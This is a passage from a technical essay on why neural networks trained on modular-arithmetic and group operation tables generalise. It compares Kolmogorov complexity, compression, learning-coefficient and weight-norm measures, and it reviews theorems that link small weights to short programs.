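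Both proofs assume that the network trains on every possible input. This leaves no cells to fill in, so the theorems explain how a network comes to implement a table, but not why it learns one completion rather than another when some cells are hidden. The p^(5/3) result of Mohamadi and colleagues covers hidden cells, but it assumes that the network already fits the visible ones with small weights.

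### Identity, commutativity and subgroups

Someone solving the five-letter puzzle by hand may use general rules, such as the rule that combining an element with the identity leaves that element unchanged. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such rules in transformers and simpler networks trained on group tables.

The evidence was clearest for commutativity. During training on modular addition, networks began to give the same answer for a∘b and b∘a sooner than for other pairs of cells with equal results. Their internal activations were also more alike for a∘b and b∘a than for those other pairs. When Kvinge and colleagues left one symbol out of training entirely, the networks' answers for a∘b and b∘a with that symbol still agreed more often than chance, but the agreement did not improve as training went on.

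Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that networks treat the identity e as special. Accuracy on its row and column followed accuracy on the rest of the table, and no network could reliably work out that g∘e = g for a symbol g absent from its training data. They point out that commutativity helps throughout the table, whereas the identity rule covers only 2n − 1 of the n² cells in a table with n symbols. The rotation circuit doesn't need the identity rule, because it handles the identity, 0, like any other number, as a turn of 0°.

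Networks did not learn a subgroup's cells before the rest of the table. However, a simple classifier could often detect from a network's activations whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup, and it did so more accurately than for random sets of the same size. Its accuracy varied between runs, even when the networks themselves were accurate.

On the tests with unseen symbols, these networks behave differently from an ideal learner that prefers short programs. For modular addition, every key that fits enough visible cells gives e the number 0. Adding 0 leaves any number unchanged, so g∘e = g under all the tied keys, whatever number an unseen g has. Under all of them, g∘a = a∘g as well, so the ideal learner would pass both tests. The networks fail the first and tend only weakly to pass the second. Part of the reason may be that a network has no trained input for a symbol it has never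 seen, and has never been trained to give that symbol as an answer.

### A simple function and a short implementation

On an ordinary computer, "add and take the remainder" is a shorter program than the rotation circuit, which needs cosines, a list of frequencies and a comparison of 113 scores. But a transformer has no instruction for taking a remainder. Its layers mostly multiply, add and replace negative numbers with 0, and adding angles on a circle gives the remainder without an extra step. The transformer also has to learn something about each arbitrary symbol, whatever method it uses. It stores this in the symbols' positions on the circles, which act like the key in the 705-bit description of addition modulo 97.

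Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this difference, because it is a property of the table and not of any particular way of computing it. A network that had stored all 12,769 answers modulo 113 would compute the same function as one that computes them by rotation, so K would be the same for both. In Solomonoff induction the distinction hardly matters, since a function is simple exactly when it has a short program. It matters for networks because training changes a network's actual weights, so two networks that agree on every cell can still respond differently to the next training step.

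The number of weights doesn't measure the length of an implementation either, because a network has just as many when it has only memorised its training cells. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, from January 2026, therefore looks for an "effective program" within the weights. It compares a network to a chip with a fixed grid of generic components that an engineer can configure into simple or complicated circuits. The essay uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. It hypothesises that deep learning searches for simple programs of this kind, by very different means from Solomonoff induction.

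The essay describes the rotation circuit, one of its main examples, as "in a sense, simpler" than thousands of stored answers, but leaves open whether training favours simplicity. It also acknowledges that such examples show only that networks can learn compositional solutions, not that they consistently favour simple ones. The hypothesis is hard to test because there is no agreed way yet to measure the length of an effective program.

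The results of Marchetti and colleagues show how much the length of a function's implementation can depend on the type of program or network that computes it. An ordinary program for multiplying k group elements is a short loop that hardly grows with k. The function is equally simple whatever computes it, but a two-layer network needs a number of hidden units that grows exponentially with k. A recurrent network, which reuses the same weights at each step, can compute the product in k steps, and a deep network can compute it in about log k layers by combining neighbouring pairs.

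### Is there a simplest circuit?

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. All of them used rotations, but at different frequencies.

| Starting point | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Part of this variation follows from the symmetry of the table. As with the keys modulo 97, multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor leaves the table unchanged but can turn any frequency into any other. Frequency 14 is frequency 1 with every number multiplied by 14. Because this multiplication only renames the symbols, a measure of simplicity that ignores their names must rate all 56 single-frequency circuits as equal. But the runs also differ in how many frequencies they use. Renaming can't turn a circuit with three frequencies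 into one with five, so such a measure could rate them differently.

The simplest solution, if simplicity means having the fewest parts, uses a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues note that networks can learn such solutions but rarely do, because the right answer scores barely higher than the next best answer (1 against 0.998 modulo 113). They prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies modulo 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. The largest possible lead requires all the frequencies, and one-layer networks without a trainable input layer learn them all. Training thus seems to balance the number of parts against the size of the lead, and the balance depends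 on the architecture.

For S₅, Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer simple representations, using matrix size as a rough measure of complexity. Over 50 random starting points, networks most often learned the sign and the standard representation, and never the one with 6 × 6 matrices. But they commonly learned those with 5 × 5 matrices, although 4 × 4 matrices are enough to identify every element. They also preferred the standard representation to another with matrices of the same size, even though the other would have given a lower loss for the same weight norm (the overall size of the parameters). Matrix size therefore predicts the choice only roughly, and in this comparison weight norm predicts the wrong representation.

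## Do networks become simpler when they start to generalise?

Researchers can track a network's complexity during training without identifying the circuit it contains. Nearly all of the several measures they have proposed fall at around the time the network generalises. However, none of these measures is Kolmogorov complexity itself, and it is harder to show that the fall causes the generalisation than that the two coincide.

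### Compressing the weights

No program can compute K, but any file compressor gives an upper bound, because the compressed file and the decompressor together make a program that reproduces the original. On a network's raw weights this works badly. The weights start out random and training leaves much of that randomness in place, so the compressor mostly stores noise. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, ran a standard compressor, bzip2, on the raw weights, and the file size hardly changed during training. They therefore remove detail that the network doesn't need before they compress it:

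1. Write each grid of weights as a sum of simple grids, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. Keep the largest of these until they make up a chosen share of the total, provided that this leaves fewer numbers to store.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a chosen step size.
3. Run the reduced network on the training cells, and reject it if the loss has changed by more than a set tolerance.
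4. Compress the reduced network with bzip2 and count the bits.
5. Repeat with other shares and step sizes, and keep the smallest file.

The main experiments use a tolerance of 1. If the loss is in the usual natural-logarithm units, the typical probability of the right symbol can fall from nearly 100 per cent to about 37 per cent, still far above chance (1/113).

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six random starting points. The networks saw 20 per cent of the table for addition and multiplication, and 30 per cent for subtraction and division. Some runs included regularisation, meaning extra terms or steps that hold the network's complexity down. In these runs, the compressed size rose while the network memorised its training cells, then fell as its accuracy on the hidden cells rose. Without regularisation, no network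 generalised and the compressed size stayed high. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

In the main curves, though, the training method favoured the kind of simplicity that the compressor measures. Besides weight decay and random noise in the weights, it included a penalty on grids that need many of the simple grids in step 1. Some of the fall could therefore come from the penalty rather than from discovering a rule. When DeMoss and colleagues left out step 1 and only rounded the weights, the files were about twice as large. With rounding alone, the rise and fall also disappeared for addition and subtraction trained with ordinary weight decay.

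### What the compressed size says about K

We can describe an operation table by giving a compressed network and a fixed program that unpacks the weights and runs the network on every pair of symbols. If the compressed network still gets every cell right, the table's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the network's compressed size plus the length of the program.

For these tables the bound is too high to be useful. A single layer of the transformer has nearly 200,000 weights, which take more than six million bits at 32 bits each. DeMoss and colleagues report compressing 30 to 40 times better than simpler methods, which would still leave roughly 150,000 to 200,000 bits. Listing the whole table modulo 113 takes only 87,000 bits, and addition with its key takes about 810 if the program is again 200 bits long. They also tried to derive a guaranteed error rate from the compressed size. With about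 2,550 training cells, their formula gives no guarantee unless the network compresses to less than about 5,100 bits, and none of the networks did.

A large compressed size is even weaker evidence about K, because the compressor may have missed a short description. Every network in these experiments probably has a short description, made up of the training program, the rule behind the table, the random-number generator's seed, and the number of training steps. If the arithmetic is repeatable, running the program with these inputs reproduces the weights exactly. A step number up to 100,000 takes only about 17 bits, so the upper bound on K is almost the same for a network that has just memorised its cells as for one that has generalised. This bound also applies to the completions that the two networks compute.

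K itself may therefore not rise and fall during training. The measured curves show only how many bits a quick decompressor needs. That is closer to the version of K that limits a program's running time, since such a limit can exclude rerunning the training, which takes far longer than unpacking a file.

### Straight lines and volumes

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, propose the linear mapping number, which estimates how many different linear formulas a network uses. They consider it a promising counterpart of K for neural networks. For each pair of inputs, they move from one to the other in small equal steps and score how closely the output follows a straight line, from 0 to 1. They arrange the scores in a square matrix and calculate an entropy S, in bits, from its eigenvalues. The linear mapping number is 2^S. If the inputs form c groups of equal size, with scores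 of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the linear mapping number is c.

Three-layer networks were trained on 80 per cent of the cells in each of the tables for addition modulo 31, the group S₄ and XOR on five-digit binary numbers (which gives 1 wherever two digits differ). The linear mapping number fell after the networks had memorised the training cells and before they generalised. It also followed the loss on the held-out cells more closely than the weight norm did. On modular addition, however, only the measurement from the first hidden layer showed this fall.

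On XOR, the number rose again after the network had generalised, from about 15 to 20, before falling back. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network switched between two correct methods. One treats the digit pairs 0, 1 and 1, 0 alike, so it has three cases for each of the five digits, while the other has four cases per digit. If so, a network can become a third more complex by this measure and still fill in the table correctly. The measure also ignores the length of each formula, so a purely linear network always scores 1, even if its formula contains a million random numbers.

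Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, instead measures how much room there is around a solution. Let V be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², both weights have to be near zero, so the region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ is 1. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂)², only the sum has to be near zero, so the region is a strip with a width proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. A low λ means that many combinations of weights do nearly the same thing.

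The theory links this volume to description length. For n examples with average loss L, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the smallest value of approximately

nL + λ log n.

The first term resembles the bits for the data in a two-part description, and the second resembles the bits for the hypothesis. Among solutions that fit equally well, the learner prefers the one with the lowest λ.

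In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated λ during training on addition modulo 53, using only the training cells. The average estimate over 100 random starting points rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on the hidden cells increased, and kept falling for a while after accuracy levelled off. The average curvature of the loss, a more familiar measure of how flat a solution is, began to rise again during that time.

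The paper's formulas do not predict this fall. For 1,024 hidden units, the formula for the trained network gives a λ of 80,896, almost the 81,408 it would have if every weight mattered separately, though Cullen and colleagues note that the value would be lower if fewer units did distinct work. The formula for the memorising stage gives at most 27,136, but it treats the first layer as fixed and counts only the output weights, so the two values are not comparable. The evidence for the fall is therefore the measured curve. Cullen and colleagues also found that the final λ grows in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalise. K could not grow with width, because all these networks compute the same table.

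### Scoring small blocks

Two further studies estimate program length from small blocks of weights. They use a catalogue that researchers made by running huge numbers of tiny abstract computers and counting how often they produced each 4 × 4 pattern of 0s and 1s. The more often a pattern appears, the shorter its estimated program, as in the universal prior. A network's score is the sum of the estimates for its distinct blocks, plus a small amount for each block that repeats.

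Zhang and colleagues scored the complexity of a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They first sorted its weights into four equal groups by size, so shrinking every weight by the same proportion could not change the score. The score stayed high while the network memorised and dropped sharply as it generalised. By the end of training, they could bypass the 16 middle layers with almost no effect on accuracy. They also present a calculation from singular learning theory in which the complexity collapses, but for a separate, much simpler model. Its training rule deletes weak weights, so the collapse is built in, and they say it proves nothing about transformers.

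Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, keep more detail about the weights. They round each weight to a whole number and write it in binary. They then score the complexity of the grid of first digits, the grid of second digits and so on, and divide the total by the score for random weights. On an operation modulo 97, this ratio also fell, though later than the other measures.

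The catalogue stops at 4 × 4 blocks, so it misses patterns that only appear over a larger area, such as a wave that runs across all 97 symbols. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues add that their estimate may be too high because scoring each digit separately misses whatever the digits have in common. In a very large network, nearly every possible block occurs somewhere, so the score mostly depends on how often blocks repeat.

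The measures also disagree about the start of training. Random weights have nearly the highest possible block score, but Liu and colleagues found an untrained network to be close to linear, which makes it simple by their measure. A claim that networks start simple, become complex and then simplify again therefore depends on whether the measure counts random starting weights as complexity.

### When a rule is cheaper than a list

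Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggest why training with weight decay would replace a memorised list with a rule. A network that already gets its training cells right can still lower the loss by raising its scores for the correct answers. This usually takes larger weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. If the network contains one circuit that has memorised answers and another that calculates them, training should strengthen the more efficient circuit, which they define as the one that produces higher scores for the same weight norm.

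Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A memorising circuit has to store another entry for each new cell, so the weight norm it needs keeps rising. A circuit that calculates answers from the rule needs no change when a cell is added, so its norm stays fixed. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay should favour memorising below that size and the rule above it.

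Explaining the delay requires one more assumption, that the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits of adjustable strength, one for the rule and one for memorising. The simulation showed grokking when the rule circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. When it was less efficient, the loss on the hidden cells never fell, and when both circuits learned equally fast, there was no delay.

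One experiment measured the weight norm that real networks need, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks that had to memorise random answers needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, while networks that used the rotation circuit needed about the same norm at every size. However, the norm varied a great deal between random starting points, and a few memorising networks needed a smaller norm than networks that used the rotation circuit.

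The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table until they were fully accurate, then on only a small part of it. If that part was small enough, accuracy on the removed cells fell almost to zero, although the networks still got the remaining cells right. The size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits.

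Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training cells, at least six ended with accuracy well above chance but well short of perfect. One run with 1,532 cells stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million passes through its training set and then rose to 100 per cent.

The argument has the same form as the break-even calculation for description length, but uses weight norm instead of bits. Modulo 113, the rule becomes shorter than a list after about 120 visible cells. Networks that had already learned the rule fell to about 70 per cent accuracy when trained further on 800 to 1,000 cells, while a network starting from random weights reached a similar accuracy with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical size is too simple, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

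### Does simplification cause generalisation?

If simplification causes a network to generalise, it should not come afterwards. The measures differ on the order of events.

| Measure | Task | When it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm (Varma and colleagues) | Addition modulo 113, one run | From step 200; loss on the hidden cells starts to fall at step 3,500 |
| Linear mapping number (Liu and colleagues) | Three group tables | After memorising, before generalising |
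| Compressed size (DeMoss and colleagues) | Four operations modulo 113 | As accuracy on the hidden cells rises |
| Local learning coefficient (Cullen and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 | While accuracy rises and for some time afterwards |
| Block score by binary digit (Bakhtiarifard and colleagues) | An operation modulo 97 | Once loss on the hidden cells has reached zero |

The change in block score in the last row can't have caused the network to generalise, because it came afterwards. Weight decay may have been removing what was left of the memorised answers, which the network no longer needed once it had learned the rule. The early fall in weight norm is a more plausible cause, but something else could have driven both that fall and the generalisation.

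Interventions are more informative than timing. When experimenters changed only the number of training cells, networks that had already learned the rule lost it. This is good evidence for circuit efficiency, because the loss would be hard to explain by the difficulty of finding the rule.

The strength of weight decay also has a large effect. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs on arithmetic modulo 97 at each of eight strengths, where 1 is the strength Power and colleagues usually used.

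| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average steps until they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 at each | |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | |

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives from a linear model that the delay should be inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and reports that modular addition follows this pattern. In the table, the number of steps falls only sixfold when weight decay rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.

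The networks do not all generalise at the same weight size. With weight decay at 0.1, the study's measure of weight size fell from 13,419 when the networks had memorised their cells to 1,942 after they generalised. With weight decay at 2, the measure was only 599 at memorisation, yet seven of the ten networks never generalised. The three that did ended at 602, so their weights had not shrunk further.

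Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed on S₅. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. They conclude that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of the benefit.

The S₅ result may partly reflect training speed. These runs stopped after 100,000 steps, and training takes much longer when less of the table is visible, so anything that speeds up training will appear to reduce the data needed. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay speeds up training mainly by preventing rounding errors and stopping the network from merely scaling up its outputs. On their account, weight decay lets learning continue but need not select the simpler completion. This would explain the faster training, but not why networks abandon a rule when cells are removed.

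Networks can also generalise without weight decay, as in the million-step division run. Gromov trained two-layer networks on modular addition by plain gradient descent, with no regularisation and 49 per cent of the table visible. The networks generalised after a delay, and their weight norms began to grow as they did so, which shows that generalisation does not require a falling weight norm. The result also suggests that the unregularised networks of DeMoss and colleagues, which never generalised, might have done so with longer training or a different set-up.

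Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, but more weakly, which would explain why networks take longer to generalise without weight decay. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute until someone measures that preference on operation tables.

Other penalties can replace the one on weight norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes networks that learned modular addition with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. These networks generalised even though their ordinary weight norm, based on squares, increased. A penalty that favours sums of few simple grids, like those in the compression method, also led to generalisation. These results are evidence against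 weight norm being the only relevant measure of simplicity, but they fit the broader idea that some pressure towards simplicity helps.

The delay also occurs in models that have no circuits. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced it in linear regression with two training points and four input features, three of them irrelevant, though they had to start the model with almost all its weight on the irrelevant features. They also found a delay in Gaussian processes, which predict new cases from their similarity to known ones. So delayed generalisation alone is not evidence that a learner has replaced a list with an algorithm. However, they saw no grokking in either kind of model when they removed the term that penalises complexity, so some pressure towards simplicity seems necessary for grokking in these models.

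Larger starting weights also lengthen the delay before generalisation, according to experiments and a proof cited in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. Varma and colleagues note that very large starting weights can produce grokking even on tasks other than arithmetic, because the network memorises quickly and weight decay then needs time to shrink the weights. Much of a long delay may therefore be time spent shrinking weights that started too large. Shortening the delay makes the network fill in the hidden cells correctly sooner, but it doesn't make the correct completion any simpler.

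## Why might small weights mean short programs?

Weight decay penalises large weights, so it would favour simple operations only if functions with short programs also needed less total weight than others. Musat (2026) proves such a link in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* for one type of network and for functions that are complex enough.

### The theorem

In Musat's networks, every weight is a whole-number multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum. To measure the size of a network, raise the absolute value of each weight to a power p, which can be any number from 1 upwards, and add up the results. The total is written ‖θ‖ₚᵖ. With p = 2 it is the sum of squares, the usual target of weight decay. Among all the networks that compute a function f, take the one with the smallest total. Then

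min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ∼ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

The left side is close to the number of connections. Each nonzero weight has a size of at least δ, so it adds at least 1 to the left side, and exactly 1 if it is δ or −δ. If the formula were exact for a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, that function would need about 50,000 nonzero weights.

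The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. After each round, the network's working memory grows by one position, and the network can output a symbol or stop. An ordinary transformer applies each layer once, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps, and some programs need more. K is defined over all programs, so the theorem needs networks that can run any program, and looping makes this possible.

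Fixed precision limits how much information a weight can hold. If weights could be any real numbers, a single weight below 0.001 could contain the whole modulo-97 table in its later decimal places. A network could then have a tiny norm even if the function it computed had no short program.

### From a network to a program

One half of the proof turns any network into a program. Suppose N of the network's weights are nonzero. A neuron with no nonzero weight leading into it contributes nothing, so we can delete it. That leaves at most about N neurons, so each grid of weights has at most about N rows and N columns.

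The program then lists the nonzero weights. For each row it gives the number of such weights, and for each weight it gives the column and the value. A column number takes log₂ N bits. If the weights are all δ or −δ, everything else takes a number of bits proportional to N. With a fixed program that simulates any network of this type, the total is

K(f) ≤ N log₂ N + cN

for some constant c. Larger weights take more bits to write down, but they also add more to the norm, so the same limit holds with ‖θ‖ₚᵖ/δᵖ in place of N. Solving for the norm shows that it can't be much smaller than K/log₂ K.

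### From a program to a network

The other half has to fit a program of K bits into about K/log₂ K weights. Musat encodes the program in the positions of weights that all have the same value, δ. In a 4 × 4 grid, there are 560 ways to place three nonzero weights, so their positions can store 9 bits. In a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, the positions of 1,000 nonzero weights can store about 11,400 bits, or more than 11 bits per weight.

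For a string of n bits, Musat uses a grid with about n/(log₂ n)² rows and the same number of columns. The number of nonzero weights in the grid approaches n/log₂ n as n grows. The network reads the grid with two pointers, one for the row and one for the column. In each round it reads one entry and moves the column pointer forward, and at the end of a row it also moves the row pointer. The pointers and the rest of the reading mechanism need at most 11 extra weights per row, plus 10 overall. For long strings this is a small part of the total, because the number of rows grows more slowly than n/log₂ n.

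The network copies the entries into its working memory, next to its input. Another part of the network simulates a universal computer, which decodes the entries into a program and runs it on the input. This part is the same size for every program, so its size also becomes negligible when the program is long.

### Generalisation and compression

Since every network now has a description in bits, the Occam bound applies to it. Take δ = 1 and write S for ‖θ‖ₚᵖ. With probability at least 1 − ε, every network that fits n independent examples and always halts has an error rate below

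(S log₂ S + CS + ln(1/ε)) / n,

where C is a constant that Musat doesn't calculate. The total number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network gets the same guarantee as a small one if their norms are equal. For networks that make some training errors, a similar bound adds a square-root term to the training error.

Even with C set to zero, the bound for 4,704 visible cells of the modulo-97 table falls below 100 per cent only if S is less than about 520. The transformer of Power and colleagues has about 400,000 parameters, and ordinary weight decay makes weights small but sets few of them exactly to zero.

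Musat also shows that a penalty on the norm can produce nearly optimal compression. Suppose a learner minimises its loss in bits plus λ‖θ‖ₚᵖ, and let B be the length of the shortest two-part description of the data, as in MDL. If λ is set so that each weight of size δ adds about log₂ B bits to the penalty, which is roughly the length of an address, the weights the learner chooses also give a two-part description. The ratio of that description's length to B approaches 1 as the tasks become more complex. Nobody knows B in advance, but a rough guess is enough, because a guess ten times too high adds only 3.3 bits to the penalty per weight.

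However, nearly optimal compression doesn't guarantee the right completion. Addition modulo 97 with one altered hidden cell takes about 20 bits more to describe than plain addition, or 3 per cent of 705 bits, and this percentage shrinks as the modulus grows. A learner could therefore choose the altered table every time and still satisfy the theorem. Musat acknowledges that the function with the lowest penalised loss need not be the one with the shortest description.

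### Training and random weights

These results concern the best network among all sizes and all settings of the weights. Musat stresses that they don't cover training, which may never reach that network. For example, some of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained with weight decay stayed between memorising and generalising.

The theorem doesn't turn the weight norm into a version of the universal prior. Dividing a function's probability by some constant for each extra unit of norm, the obvious way to build such a prior, gives probabilities that sum to infinity whatever the constant. The number of functions nearly doubles with each extra bit of K, while the norm grows only as K/log₂ K, so the probabilities fall too slowly for the sum to be finite.

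Drawing the weights at random doesn't solve the problem, at least in the cases that Musat examined. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and keep enlarging the network. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value falls to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost none of the networks we draw ever output anything. To output a symbol, a network needs a neuron with one nonzero weight leading in and another leading out to the switch that controls output. In a network with a million weights, of which ten on average are nonzero, the chance of having such a neuron is at most 1 in 10,000.

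Musat calls this negative result partial. Random networks with large norms might still compute simple functions more often than complex ones, and the result doesn't cover priors that also vary the size of the network. It also doesn't apply to networks without loops, for which Musat cites more positive findings.

### The theorem at the size of a table

The networks in the table experiments don't loop, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Even for looped networks, the modulo-97 table is too small for Musat's construction. The figures that follow are direct calculations from that construction, not published results.

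The grid for n bits has about n²/(log₂ n)⁴ entries. Musat's formula for the number of nonzero weights works only if the grid has more than n entries, so n has to exceed (log₂ n)⁴, which happens above n = 65,536. Listing the entire modulo-97 table takes only about 62,100 bits, so the construction gives no bound for this table, whether the network stores the list or the 705-bit rule. Above the threshold, the formula approaches n/log₂ n slowly. It gives 7.5 times that many weights for a string of a million bits and 2.1 times as many for a trillion bits.

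A different grid size does give a bound. The last column below uses the grid that needs the fewest weights in total, with δ = 1.

| What the network stores | Bits | Bits / log₂(bits) | Nonzero weights for the grid and its reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 with its key | 705 | 75 | about 550 |
| All 9,409 cells | 62,100 | 3,900 | about 15,800 |

For the addition rule, the reader needs more weights than the program it reads does. Neither row counts the weights for the part that decodes the grid and runs the program. The rule still needs far fewer weights than the list, but these counts are upper limits for one design, and another network might need far fewer for either table.

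The dependence on a reference machine would remain however finely we divided the grid. The least norm of a looped network that computes the rival to addition is the same whether we measure K on an ordinary machine or on V, the machine built to favour the rival. The theorem can hold for both machines only because it describes the limit of large K, so we can't use it to tell which of two particular tables has the smaller norm.

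### Short formulas in a two-layer network

The link between weights and simplicity is exact at every size for one kind of small network without loops. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*. The inputs and outputs are 0s and 1s, and the first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit detects one pattern, such as "x is 1 and y is 0", and the network outputs 1 if any unit detects its pattern. The network is therefore equivalent to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which joins several "and" clauses with "or".

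XOR has the formula "(x and not y) or (y and not x)". A network that computes it needs two hidden units, which compute x − y and y − x and replace negative results with 0. Its four nonzero first-layer weights match the formula's four mentions of variables. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), proves that the smallest possible number of nonzero first-layer weights always equals the length of the shortest formula, counted in mentions of variables. The network may also reverse its final answer without adding to the weight count.

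A function with a short program can need a long formula. The parity of k bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A short loop can compute it, but its shortest formula contains k × 2^(k−1) mentions of the bits, or 448 for seven bits. In the thesis's experiments, networks with seven inputs learned from up to 96 of the 128 possible cases. A penalty on the norm greatly improved accuracy on the hidden cases for parities of up to four bits, and for four bits the network learned the shortest formula. The penalty didn't help with longer parities, and for the parity of all seven bits, accuracy on the hidden cases fell as the training data increased.

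Suppose a learner has seen 127 of the 128 cases of seven-bit parity. A formula that completes the last case correctly mentions variables 448 times, while one that completes it wrongly mentions them only 441 times. If the right answer is 1, the case needs its own clause of seven variables, and answering 0 removes that clause. If the right answer is 0, all seven cases that differ from it in one bit have the answer 1, so answering 1 lets each of their clauses drop one variable. A learner that prefers the shortest formula therefore gets the last case wrong even after seeing all the others. A learner that prefers short programs would normally get it right, because treating the case as an exception would make the program longer.

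In this kind of network, small weights don't favour addition in the five-letter puzzle either. Each possible answer has its own network, with one input for each row letter and one for each column letter. No two of the five cells that contain d share a row or column, so each cell needs its own clause with two mentions, one for the row and one for the column. That makes 10 mentions for d and 50 for the whole table. The rival also has each letter once in every row and column, so it needs 50 too. Modulo 97, addition and every other table with this property need 18,818. The rotation circuit has to add the contributions of many weights of different sizes, which the networks in the table experiments can do but these networks can't. Whether small weights favour addition thus depends on which operations the network can carry out with small weights.

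### Circuit size

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) connects weights with a broader measure, circuit size. A circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, has no loops, and computes its output in a fixed number of steps; its size is the number of gates. For functions of real numbers, Jacot measures how fast the smallest circuit must grow as the permitted error ε shrinks.

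The networks are ResNets, in which each layer adds its result to its input. Jacot uses a measure called R instead of the ordinary weight norm. R is based on the sum of the weights' absolute values, each multiplied by how strongly the network's output responds to that weight. The proofs use a version of R that replaces these responses with upper bounds that are easier to handle.

If R is small, most of the network's connections are unnecessary. Deleting connections at random and strengthening the rest can leave about R²/ε² of them while changing the output by only about ε. A circuit of roughly that size can then replace the network. Conversely, a few neurons can imitate each gate of a circuit, using the minimum of two numbers for AND, the maximum for OR and a change of sign for NOT.

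The two directions match less closely than the two halves of Musat's proof. Turning a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit whose gate count is at most about the square of the smallest possible. If addition modulo 97 with its key took 300 gates, that limit would be about 90,000, which would not rule out a simple circuit that lists all 9,409 answers using about 75,000 gates. R also depends on how smooth the function is, not just on its circuit size.

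Jacot's main reason for optimism is a theorem about averages of functions. Suppose many functions are equally hard to compute, and their circuits have to grow faster than 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks. Then a circuit for their average needs at most a constant multiple of the gates for one of them, because it can sample the functions instead of computing them all, using many rough versions and only a few accurate ones. This makes the set of functions with a given circuit complexity almost convex, and minimising over a convex set is usually much easier than searching through circuits one by one. Jacot hopes to prove that gradient descent benefits from this, but so far the theorem, like Musat's, doesn't cover training.

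### Paying for every step

A program can repeat an instruction a billion times without becoming longer, but a network without loops needs separate weights for each successive step, just as a circuit needs separate gates. Jacot notes that choosing the smallest circuit works less well than choosing the shortest program mainly when the program's running time is much greater than its length. For example, a short program can compute the parity of any number of bits by looping over them, while the circuits here use four gates for each XOR and so grow with the number of bits.

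| Bits | Program | Gates in the circuit | Mentions in the shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | a short loop | 24 | 448 |
| 20 | the same loop | 76 | about 10 million |
| 100 | the same loop | 396 | about 6 × 10³¹ |

An operation table could also have a short program that takes a very long time to run. For example, a program might fill each cell of a 97 × 97 grid by scrambling the row and column numbers a billion times. The table's Kolmogorov complexity would be low, and Solomonoff induction would eventually predict its hidden cells. But a small network without loops could not carry out a billion steps, so unless the scrambling had a shortcut, the network could do little better than memorise the table. Jacot's upper limit on the number of circuits of each size implies that nearly all random tables this large need more than 2,500 gates. Without a shortcut, the scrambled table would need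 a circuit similar in size to a random table's, even though its program would be about as short as the one for addition.

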